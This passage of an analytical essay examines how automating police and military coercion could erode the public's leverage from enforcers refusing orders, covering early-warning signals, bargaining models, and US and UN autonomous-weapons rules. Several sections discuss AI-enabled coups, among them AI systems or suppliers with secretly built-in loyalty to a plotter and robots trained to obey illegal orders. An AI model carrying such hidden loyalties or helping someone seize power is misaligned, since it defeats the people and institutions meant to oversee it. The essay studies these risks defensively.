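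If such a system worked, it would best support the threshold view. It would do every task needed to win one kind of confrontation, so a city that bought it could stop needing its riot police as soon as the last part worked.

### Why low automation can't settle the dispute

If machines do 5% of the coercive work, *L* is 0.95 under the straight-line view and 1 under the threshold view. That difference would be almost impossible to detect, because an uprising's outcome also depends on crowd size, the economy, luck and the army's mood.

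A rough calculation shows how hard it would be. Suppose an uprising has a 53% chance of success when people do all the coercive work, and that this chance falls in proportion to *L*. A researcher compares a group of uprisings at a given level of automation with an equally large group at zero automation. The last column of the table gives the number of uprisings needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the straight-line decline at the usual 5% significance level.

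| Automated share (*a*) | Chance of success, straight line | Chance of success before the threshold | Uprisings needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50% | 53% | about 5,600 |
| 0.1 | 48% | 53% | about 1,400 |
| 0.2 | 42% | 53% | about 340 |
| 0.5 | 27% | 53% | about 50 |

Stephan and Chenoweth studied 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns spanning more than a century. *Security force disloyalty in nonviolent and violent campaigns, 1970–2013* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer dataset, but it doesn't extend much closer to the present and ends before police forces had bought most of the machines described here. Even a perfect record of every uprising up to 2013 would contain almost no variation in the share of coercion that was automated.

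More cases wouldn't solve every problem, because governments that expect trouble are more likely to buy surveillance, and people are less likely to rise up where they expect security forces to shoot. If automation discouraged all but the most promising uprisings, the remaining ones might succeed as often as before, and popular leverage would seem to have survived. A ruler with new machines might instead provoke protests by withdrawing concessions, making uprisings more common even as each became less likely to succeed.

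Evidence from low automation can still count against theories in which a small amount of automation has a large effect. In one earlier example, nine machines in random posts destroyed most of the leverage in a unit of 100 soldiers. If leverage in real armies were that fragile, refusals should already be disappearing in countries that have automated a tenth of the relevant posts. The refusals in Bangladesh and Madagascar don't test this, because cameras and office software hadn't taken over soldiers' posts. We would learn more from one large uprising against a force that had replaced even a tenth of its riot police with robots than from many more uprisings against ordinary police.

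## What each view implies for early warning

If popular leverage shrinks with each step of automation, its effects on a ruler's behaviour should shrink too, and an observer can track them from year to year. If leverage lasts until a threshold, those effects can stay strong until shortly before it collapses, so the observer has to estimate how far away the threshold is. The evidence so far can't show which view is right, so a careful observer would do both. Both methods are inferred from the two views and aren't established measures.

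### Outcomes that should change gradually

A ruler who needs his enforcers less will probably employ fewer of them relative to the population, pay them less and concede less to protesters. He will probably also suffer less harm when enforcers refuse orders. An observer could track many of these changes through budgets, recruitment notices and news reports, but none of them is easy to interpret.

If a country goes from 300 police officers per 100,000 people to 200, machines may have replaced the officers, or the government may have run short of money to pay them. Staffing can also grow during automation. Chinese counties spent more on public security after they introduced digital surveillance.

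Officers' pay might help an observer tell the two views apart. It should fall if machines can do the officers' work, but officers who do a job that machines can't may be able to demand more. Suppose machines do half of a force's work, and the ruler doubles the machine input without giving the machines new tasks. In the constant-elasticity formula, people's share of the combined contribution falls from 50% to 41% if the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 2, and rises to 67% if it is 0.5. If pay followed contribution, a rise in people's share of the security budget would suggest a bottleneck. But rulers also raise police pay before elections or during wars, so one year's budget would be weak evidence.

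Concessions are also an ambiguous sign of popular leverage. Slantchev and Matush (2019), in *The Authoritarian Wager*, point out that authoritarian rulers sometimes allow political action even when reliable security forces could prevent it. A ruler who permits a march may therefore be confident in his police, or in his machines, rather than afraid of the marchers. A concession that leaves him worse off, such as cancelling a tax, is better evidence that he needed to make it.

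A low count of refusals could mean that popular leverage is strong, because the ruler is afraid to order a crackdown, or that there is none, because enforcers know that refusing no longer achieves anything. Recording how the ruler responds to each refusal is more useful. He probably needed a battalion if he backs down when it refuses, but not if he sends drones and carries on.

### Measuring the distance to a threshold

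On the threshold view, all of these outcomes could look normal even when machines already do 90% of the work. An observer therefore needs to list the tasks in a crackdown and record whether each still needs people, how many, and how long the machines could operate without them.

Job titles are a poor guide to whether coercion still depends on people. Sania and colleagues use the term "symbolic safeguards" for accountability processes that nobody meaningfully enforces. An officer assigned to approve each arrest can't delay arrests by withholding approval if the software goes ahead after ten seconds without an answer. But a patrol robot that seems to work alone may depend on a technician who resets it every morning.

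Exercises are better evidence than sales brochures. For the Chinese riot-control scenario, an observer would want to know whether anyone has run all four phases in sequence with a crowd that didn't go home and supervisors who couldn't intervene. Even then, a three-hour exercise wouldn't test maintenance. An army may also have an innocent reason to practise without operators, such as preparing for an enemy that could jam its signals, so the exercise would show what the machines can do but not what the ruler intends.

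The number of people who must cooperate also depends on how long the crackdown lasts. A crackdown might require 20 operators for a day but 200 people, including mechanics and drivers, for a month. Who chooses these people matters as much as how many there are, since a ruler can fill 20 posts with relatives.

An observer also has to ask what those outside the plot would do. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, argues that a plotter could succeed if 10% of AI systems were secretly loyal to him and the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. In that case, an inventory that counted the 90% as a safeguard would be badly wrong.

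Davidson also expects a head of state with a robot army to use no more force than necessary, because a ruler benefits from looking legitimate. The machines could therefore pass the threshold without any public show of force. The first visible sign might be the ruler ignoring court rulings he would once have obeyed.

### When an alarm would sound

Suppose machines do 20% of coercive work now and take over another ten percentage points each year, reaching 100% in year 8. An alarm sounds when the refusal loss, *L*, falls to half its original value of 1. If human and machine work simply add up, the alarm sounds in year 3, five years before full automation. If σ is 2, it sounds when machines do about 71% of the work, in about year 5, which leaves about three years. With strict bottlenecks, it sounds only at full automation, leaving no time to respond.

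But full automation may be the wrong deadline. When *L* is a half, machines alone can supply half of the ruler's full capacity, so an alarm at that point comes too late for any confrontation he can win with less. The table shows when machines alone would be enough if the force he needs, *R*, is 30% or 60% of full capacity.

| How machines and people combine | Alarm sounds (year) | Machines can win alone, *R* = 0.3 (year) | Machines can win alone, *R* = 0.6 (year) |
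|---|---|---|---|
| Fully interchangeable (additive case) | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| σ = 2 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| σ = 1.1 | 7.4 | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| σ of 1 or less | 8 | 8 | 8 |

In the additive case, the alarm sounds two years after the ruler can first win the smaller confrontation without people. A more sensitive alarm, set to sound when *L* falls to 0.9, would help in some cases. If σ is 2, it would sound just after year 1, more than two years before the ruler could win that confrontation with machines alone. If σ is 1.1, it would sound in about year 6, less than a year before the ruler could do so.

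These alarms also depend on measuring *L*, which nobody can do directly without a general refusal. An observer would have to estimate it from the automated share and a guess about σ. A simpler alarm would go off when machines do half the work. That would happen in year 3 in every row of the table, giving five years' notice even with strict bottlenecks. But with strict bottlenecks the public would have lost no leverage by then, as measured by *L*, so the warning would be hard to believe.

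### Slower recovery before a tipping point

Some systems recover from shocks more and more slowly as they approach a tipping point. The ecologist Marten Scheffer and his co-authors proposed in 2009 that this "critical slowing down" could give early warning in systems as different as lakes and financial markets. The forces that pull the system back to normal weaken, so each disturbance lasts longer. This makes successive measurements more alike and usually makes fluctuations larger, because one disturbance hasn't faded before the next arrives.

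Suppose the number of police officers calling in sick jumps after a violent night, and half of the remaining increase disappears each week. A year later, after a similar night, only a tenth disappears each week. The correlation between one week's figure and the next has risen from 0.5 to 0.9. If random disturbances of the same size continue, the variance of the weekly figures will be about four times as large.

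The method has worked in a controlled setting. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) reports an experiment in which researchers gradually added top predators to a lake over three years and used a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared in the altered lake more than a year before its food web had finished changing.

In a police force, it would be hard to tell which tipping point was approaching. If sick leave were slow to return to normal, a mutiny might be close, which would be a sign of strong leverage. To detect a collapse of leverage, an observer would have to measure whatever keeps officers ready to refuse orders. For example, officers might normally criticise unlawful orders among themselves, go quiet when the ruler punishes somebody for it, and start again within a month. If they stayed quiet for three months after the next punishment, and for a year after the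 one following, their readiness to refuse together might be close to collapse.

There may be no slowing down if a new deployment causes the jump. A ruler who receives a thousand armed robots in a week changes the situation from outside, and the officers might have recovered from every shock before the delivery as quickly as ever. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) notes that some abrupt shifts occur without critical slowing down, and that slowing down can occur without an abrupt shift.

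Rare confrontations also provide little data. A country with one major uprising every four years would provide about two observations in the example's eight years. Weekly records such as sick leave would provide hundreds, but they measure willingness to refuse only indirectly.

Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, found similar difficulties with honeybees. In their mathematical models, slowing down precedes a colony's collapse, but detecting it took longer and more frequent measurements than beekeepers usually have. In real hives, signs of slowing down in the temperature records did little to distinguish colonies that later collapsed from those that survived. A fall in average temperature was a slightly better guide, though still a modest one. People who monitor police forces might likewise learn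 more from simple figures, such as the number of resignations, than from how those figures fluctuate.

### Why willingness to refuse is hard to see

In September 1977, a CIA study concluded that the Shah of Iran's position was very secure. He was in exile 16 months later. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) gives the Iranian revolution as one of several that surprised even people with excellent information. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led it, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive.

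According to Kuran, people who dislike their government hide their opposition while the opposition movement looks weak. In his model, each person weighs the rewards and punishments for publicly taking a side against the discomfort of pretending. Joining the opposition becomes more attractive as it grows, so a minor event that makes it look slightly larger can start a chain reaction like the one among Granovetter's rioters. Nobody foresees it because reluctant supporters of the government behave just like sincere ones. In *Now out of Never*, his article on the revolutions of 1989, Kuran argues that East Europeans who hid their opposition misled even themselves about the chances of an uprising.

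Enforcers probably have more reason than most people to feign loyalty, since a soldier who admits he wouldn't shoot protesters could go to prison before anyone orders him to shoot. Kuran notes that before the revolution of February 1917, people widely believed the Tsar had the army's allegiance and thought a revolution was impossible without the army's cooperation. A survey in which 95% of officers promise to obey could come from a force that would obey, or from one that would walk out as soon as the first hundred did.

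Officers' hidden willingness to refuse orders can also disappear without anyone noticing. Machines could, by chance, replace mostly officers who were secretly unwilling to shoot. The force would then be much more loyal, as in the earlier example of a ruler who dismissed sympathisers on purpose, but the remaining officers would behave as they did before. This weakens the case for relying on outcomes even if the gradual view is right, because leverage could shrink for years before a crisis revealed the loss.

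Hindsight makes past cases look easier to predict than they were. After a revolution, people reveal grievances they had hidden, and historians can find warning signs that nobody could have read at the time. Indicators tested on such accounts would therefore seem more reliable than they are.

Kuran (1995), in *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises*, argues that revolutions will continue to surprise us. Barany (2013), in *Explaining Military Responses to Revolutions*, agrees that their timing is unpredictable, but thinks an analyst who knows enough about an army, its state, its society and the international situation can make "a highly educated guess" about how the army will respond once a revolution begins. Predicting that response seems a more realistic aim for early warning than predicting when a revolution will start. Even without knowing what each officer would do, an observer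 can find out whether the force consists of conscripts or hand-picked volunteers, and update the guess when machines replace one group and not the other.

### Secrecy and false alarms

Governments have good reason to hide the information that distance indicators depend on. Sania and colleagues found that centralised AI systems, particularly in security and military institutions, often escape formal oversight. They pieced together their six cases from procurement notices, investigative reports, interviews and official statements, and acknowledge gaps. They chose only systems with enough public information in English. An inventory of bottleneck tasks would probably have a similar bias towards the systems that governments were least anxious to hide.

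Insiders could fill some of the gaps. Davidson told AXRP that employees of AI companies should decide in advance what would make them blow the whistle. He also thinks that staff asked to keep a coup secret would talk, because they belong to the wider society. But automation reduces the number of people who know enough to leak. If each person independently had a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of a leak would be nearly 100% with 1,000 people but only 18% with 20.

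According to *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012), systems that shift purely by chance can show the same statistical warning signs as systems approaching a tipping point. Researchers who studied only regimes that fell would therefore find warning signs, but wouldn't learn how often the same signs occurred in regimes that survived.

Even a fairly good alarm would often be wrong. If it has a 10% chance of a false alarm each year, the chance of at least one in eight years is 57%. Requiring two independent alarms to sound in the same year would reduce that to about 8%. However, if each alarm detects 80% of real collapses, the pair would detect only 64%. Whether false alarms or missed collapses are worse depends on what people do when they hear the alarm.

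A ruler might deliberately cause false alarms by parading robots that hidden operators control, so that his enemies believe he no longer needs an army. A count of the people needed to run the machines would be harder to fake than a parade, but also much harder for outsiders to obtain.

### Warnings that persuade people to give up

A published warning could weaken the leverage it is meant to protect. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that plotters win military coups largely by making soldiers expect them to win. A warning that machines have made refusal pointless might help a ruler in the same way, even if it came from his critics.

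Suppose a ruler needs 50 of his 100 officers to obey an order to shoot. Each officer will refuse only if he thinks refusing is likely enough to succeed, and the minimum chance they require ranges evenly from 1% to 100%. If they all believe the chance is 60%, 60 refuse and the ruler loses. If a report convinces them that machines have cut the chance to 30%, only 30 refuse and he wins, even if the report was wrong about the machines.

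This effect is an inference from how coups work, and a warning could also have the opposite effect. Officers who learn that machines will replace them in two years might decide to refuse while their refusal still matters. Much could depend on how specific the warning is. Officers who hear only that nobody can stop the machines have no reason to act, but if the warning is that the machines still need 160 operators, those 160 people learn that they have leverage.

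The more specific warning could also help the ruler decide whom to watch and which jobs to automate next. He probably already knows that he is short of mechanics, so there is little harm in publishing that. It is riskier to publish technical weaknesses that he can't see for himself, such as the fact that only one engineer can retrain the face-recognition system.

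## What each view implies for when to act

Someone who believes a warning still has to decide whether to act at once or wait. Political scientists have studied a similar decision in war, where a country that expects to grow weaker may attack while it can still win. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why countries fight when fighting destroys things they could have shared. One of his answers is that a country that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to hold back later. Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that large, rapid shifts in power cause fights in this way. Automating coercion could put the public in the position of the declining country, though neither paper is about automation.

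### A bargain while power is shifting

Suppose a ruler and the public divide a prize worth 1 each year, which might stand for public money or political rights. Both value next year's prize at 0.9 today and the following year's at 0.81, so all the prizes together are worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A fight destroys 20% of future value and leaves 8 for the winner. If the public has a 0.6 probability of winning now, fighting is worth 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 to it.

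To avoid the fight, the ruler has to make an offer worth at least 4.8. But he can hand over only this year's prize now, which is worth 1, and next year he will offer no more than the public could get by fighting then. If the public's chance of winning falls to 0.55, fighting next year will be worth 4.4, or 3.96 today. His best offer is therefore worth 1 + 3.96 = 4.96, so a deal is possible. If the chance falls to 0.10, his best offer is worth only 1.72, and the public does better by fighting now.

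Both sides would prefer to avoid that fight. If the ruler could bind himself to pay 0.48 every year, the public would get its 4.8 and he would keep 5.2, compared with the 3.2 he can expect from fighting. But a year later, 0.08 a year would be enough to prevent a fight, and everyone can foresee that he would be tempted to cut the payments.

The public can accept a fall in its chance of winning of at most about seven percentage points in one year, from 0.60 to 0.53. An expected collapse therefore puts pressure on the public to confront the ruler before the collapse happens. If the public's chance falls by only five points a year, the ruler can pay enough to keep the peace every year until the public has no chance left. The table shows the least he has to pay.

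| Year | Public's chance of winning | Value of fighting | Ruler's smallest payment that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 4.8 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 3.6 | 0.72 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 2.4 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 0.15 | 1.2 | 0.48 |
| 11 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The public never has a reason to fight, even though it ends up with nothing. Its payments start higher than they would if power were stable, because the ruler has to compensate it for what it will lose later, and they are still 0.40 in the last year before they stop. Generous concessions could accompany a steady loss of leverage. The public does get its 4.8 by its own valuation, but people who care about year 20 as much as this year would think it a terrible deal.

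The model depends on how fast the public's chance of winning a confrontation falls over time, so rapid automation could provoke one even if each step reduced leverage by the same amount. If automation took 30 years, the early steps might not provoke a confrontation on either view.

### Votes instead of money

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson apply the commitment problem to revolutions in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006). In their account, ordinary people can threaten a revolution only at certain moments, such as during an economic crisis. If the elite promises them money then, it can break the promise once the threat has passed. Giving them the vote is more credible because it lets them influence later decisions about taxes and spending. But if the threat returns often enough, the elite can keep power by paying people each time.

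Automation could remove that threat for good, so their argument suggests that people should demand lasting political rights while they still have leverage. But those rights must outlast that leverage. In the example, a ruler who breaks a constitution once the public's chance is 0.10 can cut his payments by 0.40 a year, a saving worth 4 in total. The constitution will restrain him only if he would lose more than 4 by breaking it. A court could impose such a loss if the police obeyed it, but perhaps not if only the ruler's machines could carry out its judgments. Acemoglu and Robinson also recognise that elites sometimes overthrow democracies after granting them.

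### Foresight, unity and known odds

The example assumes that the public sees the drop coming. If the public expects its chance to stay at 0.6, it will accept 0.48 this year and may discover next year that its chance is 0.10. This mistake is especially likely if leverage depends on a few bottleneck tasks, because little changes until machines take over the last of them. The ruler also has good reason to describe the purchase of those last machines as routine.

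If people know that a collapse could come but not when, a sudden loss of leverage can be as easy to accept as a gradual one. Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance that the public's chance of winning a fight will fall from 0.6 to 0.1 by the next year. Its average chance next year is then 0.55, exactly as in the gradual case, so it can accept a deal. Fighting would be better only if the yearly risk were above about 14%. The public can reason this way every year, even though the chance of a collapse within ten years is 65%.

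The public also doesn't act as one person, so the ruler can deal with the officers separately. If their support raises the public's chance of winning from 0.2 to 0.6, it adds 3.2 to the value of fighting, and the ruler saves money if he can win them over for less than that. Everyone else's threat is then worth only 1.6.

The odds are also unknown. Fearon's other main explanation for war is that each side has private information and a reason to exaggerate its strength. Suppose the public thinks it would win with probability 0.6, while the ruler has watched a successful exercise and thinks he would win with probability 0.7. The public wants at least 4.8 and the ruler wants at least 5.6, which adds up to 10.4, but they have only 10 to share. They could fight because the ruler overrates his machines, even if power weren't shifting.

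The most doubtful assumption may be that the public keeps what it wins, since a revolution could put a new ruler in charge of the same drones. If three in four victories ended with a ruler who kept everything for himself, fighting now would be worth only 1.2 to the public. The best offer before a drop to 0.10 would be worth 1.18, so the public would have little reason to fight even if it expected the drop. People who confront a ruler over automation therefore need a plan for what will happen to the drones.

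### Salami tactics

A ruler who expects resistance to a large change can make it in small steps. Thomas Schelling illustrates these "salami tactics" in *Arms and Influence* (1966) with a child whose parents have told him to stay out of the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in the water, then stands up, then wades a little, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

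A police force could start with a robot that directs traffic, then add one that patrols a station at night. Later models could carry a loudspeaker, then a net, then a taser. Few people would risk prison to stop the police from adding a net to a robot that already had a loudspeaker. In the bargaining example, the public might threaten, while its chance of winning is 0.55, to fight if that chance falls to 0.50. But once the chance had fallen, the public would do better to take the ruler's payment, and the ruler would know that.

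People could agree in advance to resist if the ruler crosses a particular line. Barry Weingast argued in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997) that a ruler can get away with abuses when citizens disagree about which ones deserve resistance. A constitution can help by giving them a shared limit. "No police machine may carry a weapon" would work better than "machines may do no more than 30% of coercive work", because people can see a gun but can't measure that percentage.

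On the gradual view, any line is somewhat arbitrary, since the step just before it does as much harm as the step just after. The threshold view suggests a natural line at the last bottleneck task. But nobody knows exactly which task that is, and once machines can do it, people may no longer have the leverage to defend the line, so it would have to come earlier. The right line also depends on how much force the ruler needs. If human and machine work add up and he needs only 30% of his full capacity, a line at automating half the work would be far too late.

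A clear line has drawbacks too. The ruler could stop just short of it and automate everything else. A ban on automated weapons, for example, would not stop him from freezing bank accounts. He could also ask for an exception in an emergency.

### Acting before the danger is certain

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma for anyone who wants to regulate a technology. Early on, the technology is easy to change, but people don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it is hard to change. Companies will have factories to protect by then, and armies will have based their training on the machines.

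A rough calculation shows how much the public could lose by waiting. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a form of automation is dangerous, in which case it would cause the public a loss of 10. A rule would prevent that automation but cause a loss of 1 in efficiency. People who campaign now have an 80% chance of getting the rule. Their expected loss is 1.2, with 0.8 from the lost efficiency and 0.4 from the risk that the campaign fails and the danger is real.

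Waiting to learn whether the danger is real may avoid an unnecessary rule, but the chance of winning a necessary one may fall in the meantime. If it falls to 30%, waiting has an expected loss of 1.46, and acting early would have been better. If it stays at 60%, the expected loss from waiting is only 0.92. Waiting and acting early have equal expected losses when the chance is about 44%.

If leverage declines gradually, the public's chance of winning a rule probably falls each year, but each year also brings some evidence of the decline. If there is a threshold, waiting can seem harmless for a long time because the public could still win a rule, and then it is suddenly too late. In the alarm example, there was no warning at all with strict bottlenecks. Waiting for leverage to fall visibly is therefore a much worse policy if there is a threshold.

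A legislature could reduce the downside of acting early by passing a rule that takes effect only later. For example, it could require its own approval before any police force acquires more than 50 armed robots. If no force ever wanted that many, the rule would have almost no downside. The government might avoid the limit by buying 49 robots for each of ten forces, so the legislature would need to count the robots across all forces.

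People can also act early without an uprising. A strike, a lawsuit or an election campaign destroys much less than the 20% assumed in the example. These methods work best while courts and elections can still restrain the ruler, which is another reason to use them before anyone is sure.

### American rules on autonomous weapons

American policy doesn't ban lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets by themselves once activated. The main rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the design of these weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. People must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they don't have to control it by hand or approve each target. A government paper from 2018 calls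 "appropriate" a flexible term.

The directive requires senior officials to approve covered weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for an urgent military need. It excludes unarmed platforms and binds only the Defense Department, so it doesn't govern the police or ICE's robot dogs. As a safeguard for popular leverage, it is vague and covers the wrong systems and agencies.

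It may also move every year. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, followed by annual reviews. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. Regular reviews could help the rules keep up with the technology, but they could also make salami tactics easier if each version loosens the rules slightly.

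Congress has mostly asked for information. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon must tell the defence committees about changes to the directive within 30 days, notify Congress of waivers, and report every year through 2029 on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. These requirements would help people notice a change but wouldn't stop it.

A draft defence bill for 2027 would go further. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished work on it on 10 June, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would put human judgment and the existing review process into law. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene or shut it down, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. The draft would also forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. But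 it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and it is less specific about domestic surveillance than rival proposals from Democratic senators. Congress was still negotiating the final bill in late November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

Enforcement may be the harder problem. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, asked officials about ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements didn't match the department's guidelines, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The office that teaches staff about the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts. The sample was small,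 and some projects were at an early stage. But the body that would test autonomous weapons under the Senate draft also faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

### The UN talks of 2026

International rules on autonomous weapons have advanced slowly, even though the weapons are not yet widespread. States have held talks since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. According to a United Nations (2026) transcript, the convention's group of governmental experts adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September. The report set out elements of an agreement "without prejudging its nature", leaving open whether it would be binding. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the group's text.

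The review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November with a compromise. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts have two years to develop an agreement and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate one immediately, which 163 states had urged in a General Assembly committee the month before.

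Under this convention, one state can block what all the others want. Seven countries had proposed starting negotiations at once, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), but the conference didn't adopt their proposal. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) lists the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents of binding commitments. Acting early can be difficult, especially when the states with the most to give up have a veto.

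Even a strong protocol might do little for popular leverage. A 2001 amendment extended the convention to civil wars but expressly excluded riots and other internal disturbances, so a ruler could comply with the protocol in every war and still use autonomous machines against protesters. But a treaty might help indirectly if it made such weapons rarer or helped people agree that nobody should use them.

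### Dividing control of the machines

Forethought recommends that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Suppose ten commanders each control a tenth of a state's machines, total capacity is the sum of human and machine work, and the ruler needs 30% of full capacity. If machines do half the work and every human enforcer refuses, he needs six commanders to obey him. At full automation he needs only three. Divided command therefore offers less protection as automation proceeds, but it still offers some at full automation.

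If the bottlenecks are strict, dividing command among ten commanders adds little until machines can do everything, because the ruler needs his human enforcers anyway. It would still insure against passing the threshold unnoticed. In both cases the commanders must be willing to intervene against each other, since three of the ten can win if the other seven do nothing. And if the ruler can dismiss commanders at will, dividing command won't restrain him for long. A legislature could appoint them for fixed terms instead. But separate commands would make a war harder to coordinate, and the commanders might fight each other.

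Forethought also wants governments to buy military AI from several independent providers, but using too few can raise the risk. Suppose a plotter needs to control 30% of the machines, and each company has a 10% chance of building in a secret loyalty. With one supplier, the risk is 10%. With three equal suppliers, one disloyal company is enough, because each controls a third of the machines, and the risk rises to 27%. With four equal suppliers, the plotter needs two, and the risk falls to about 5%. These figures assume that the companies don't share code, staff or an underlying model.

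The June memorandum also calls for several suppliers, but for a different reason, which is to prevent dependence on any one company. It instructs agencies to make sure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system on which American forces rely. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology. An army has good reason to prevent a supplier from switching off its weapons in wartime. But if the government can easily replace a company that objects, having several suppliers protects it from a disloyal company without giving any company much power to resist an unlawful order.

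### Machines that refuse and jobs reserved for people

A third proposal is to build AI systems that follow the law even when their commander does not. If this worked, it would help on both views, because the systems' refusals would replace the human refusals that automation removes. A state could then automate every coercive job and still be unable to use its machines for a coup.

Forethought describes a scenario in which this could fail. A head of state wants military robots to obey him, and the army is in a hurry because of tensions with a rival. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but don't make clear which comes first, so the robots obey some illegal orders. Even a perfectly law-abiding robot would obey a cruel order if the ruler had changed the law to permit it. The East German militiamen who refused in 1989 objected to acting against "colleagues",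 and it would be hard to write that objection into a legal rule.

Machine refusal could also disappear all at once, because one update could change every copy of the software, whereas officers each decide for themselves whether to obey. The memorandum calls for steerability in military AI, which it defines as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards chosen objectives. Whoever has that ability might be able to remove the refusals. Several people outside the ruler's control would therefore need to approve updates, though this would slow urgent repairs.

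The other approach is to reserve some bottleneck tasks for people, for example by a law that only a human officer can make an arrest or authorise lethal force. How well this works depends heavily on which view is right. If people are strictly indispensable in the remaining 20% of the work, *L* stays at 1. If human and machine work simply add together, *L* is only 0.2, and a ruler can ignore a general refusal in any confrontation that requires less than 80% of his capacity.

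A legal bottleneck is also weaker than a technical one. If robots can already make arrests, the ruler only has to repeal the rule against it. This would be harder if the robots had no arms, or if their weapons physically required two people to unlock them. Jobs reserved for humans would help the public most if many officers did them and came from all parts of society. If twenty hand-picked officers approved every arrest, that could satisfy the law while giving the public almost no leverage.

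### Military competition and repeal

Keeping people in control has military disadvantages. Autonomous weapons can keep working when an enemy jams communications, while a weapon that waits for human approval may be useless. Robots also spare soldiers from dangerous jobs. A democracy that gave up these advantages might lose a war to a dictatorship that kept them.

The Pentagon is moving in the other direction. On 30 September it announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (The Straits Times). By the article's estimate, drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, which helps to explain the urgency. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that leaders of the Pentagon's Project Agincourt set near-term deadlines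 for the command two months after the announcement.

Rules for policing can have smaller drawbacks, since a ban on armed police robots would hardly weaken an army against a foreign enemy. But the government could still send military robots into its own streets, so the ban would have to cover that use too, perhaps with a physical lock that only a court and the legislature together could release. Releasing the lock would be slow in a real invasion, but an exception for invasions would give the ruler a reason to claim that one was happening.

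These measures could also fail if a ruler repeals them. A president can change a directive by memorandum but needs Congress to change a statute. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader might remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. But it argues that a leader can't unilaterally remove some of them, such as oversight or terms of service that developers enforce technically, and that others would be harder to remove if they worked efficiently and had broad support. It adds that a leader might never think of a coup if no easy opportunity arose.

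Repeal helps the public in one way because it is visible. People may not notice fifty more drones, but they can notice when a government abolishes the rule that only officers make arrests. If that happened while the ruler still needed those officers, people would know they had little time left to refuse. On the gradual view, they would have lost part of their leverage by then, so the rule would have to be in place early. On the threshold view, they might still have nearly all of it, provided the machines couldn't take over the officers' work the day after the repeal.
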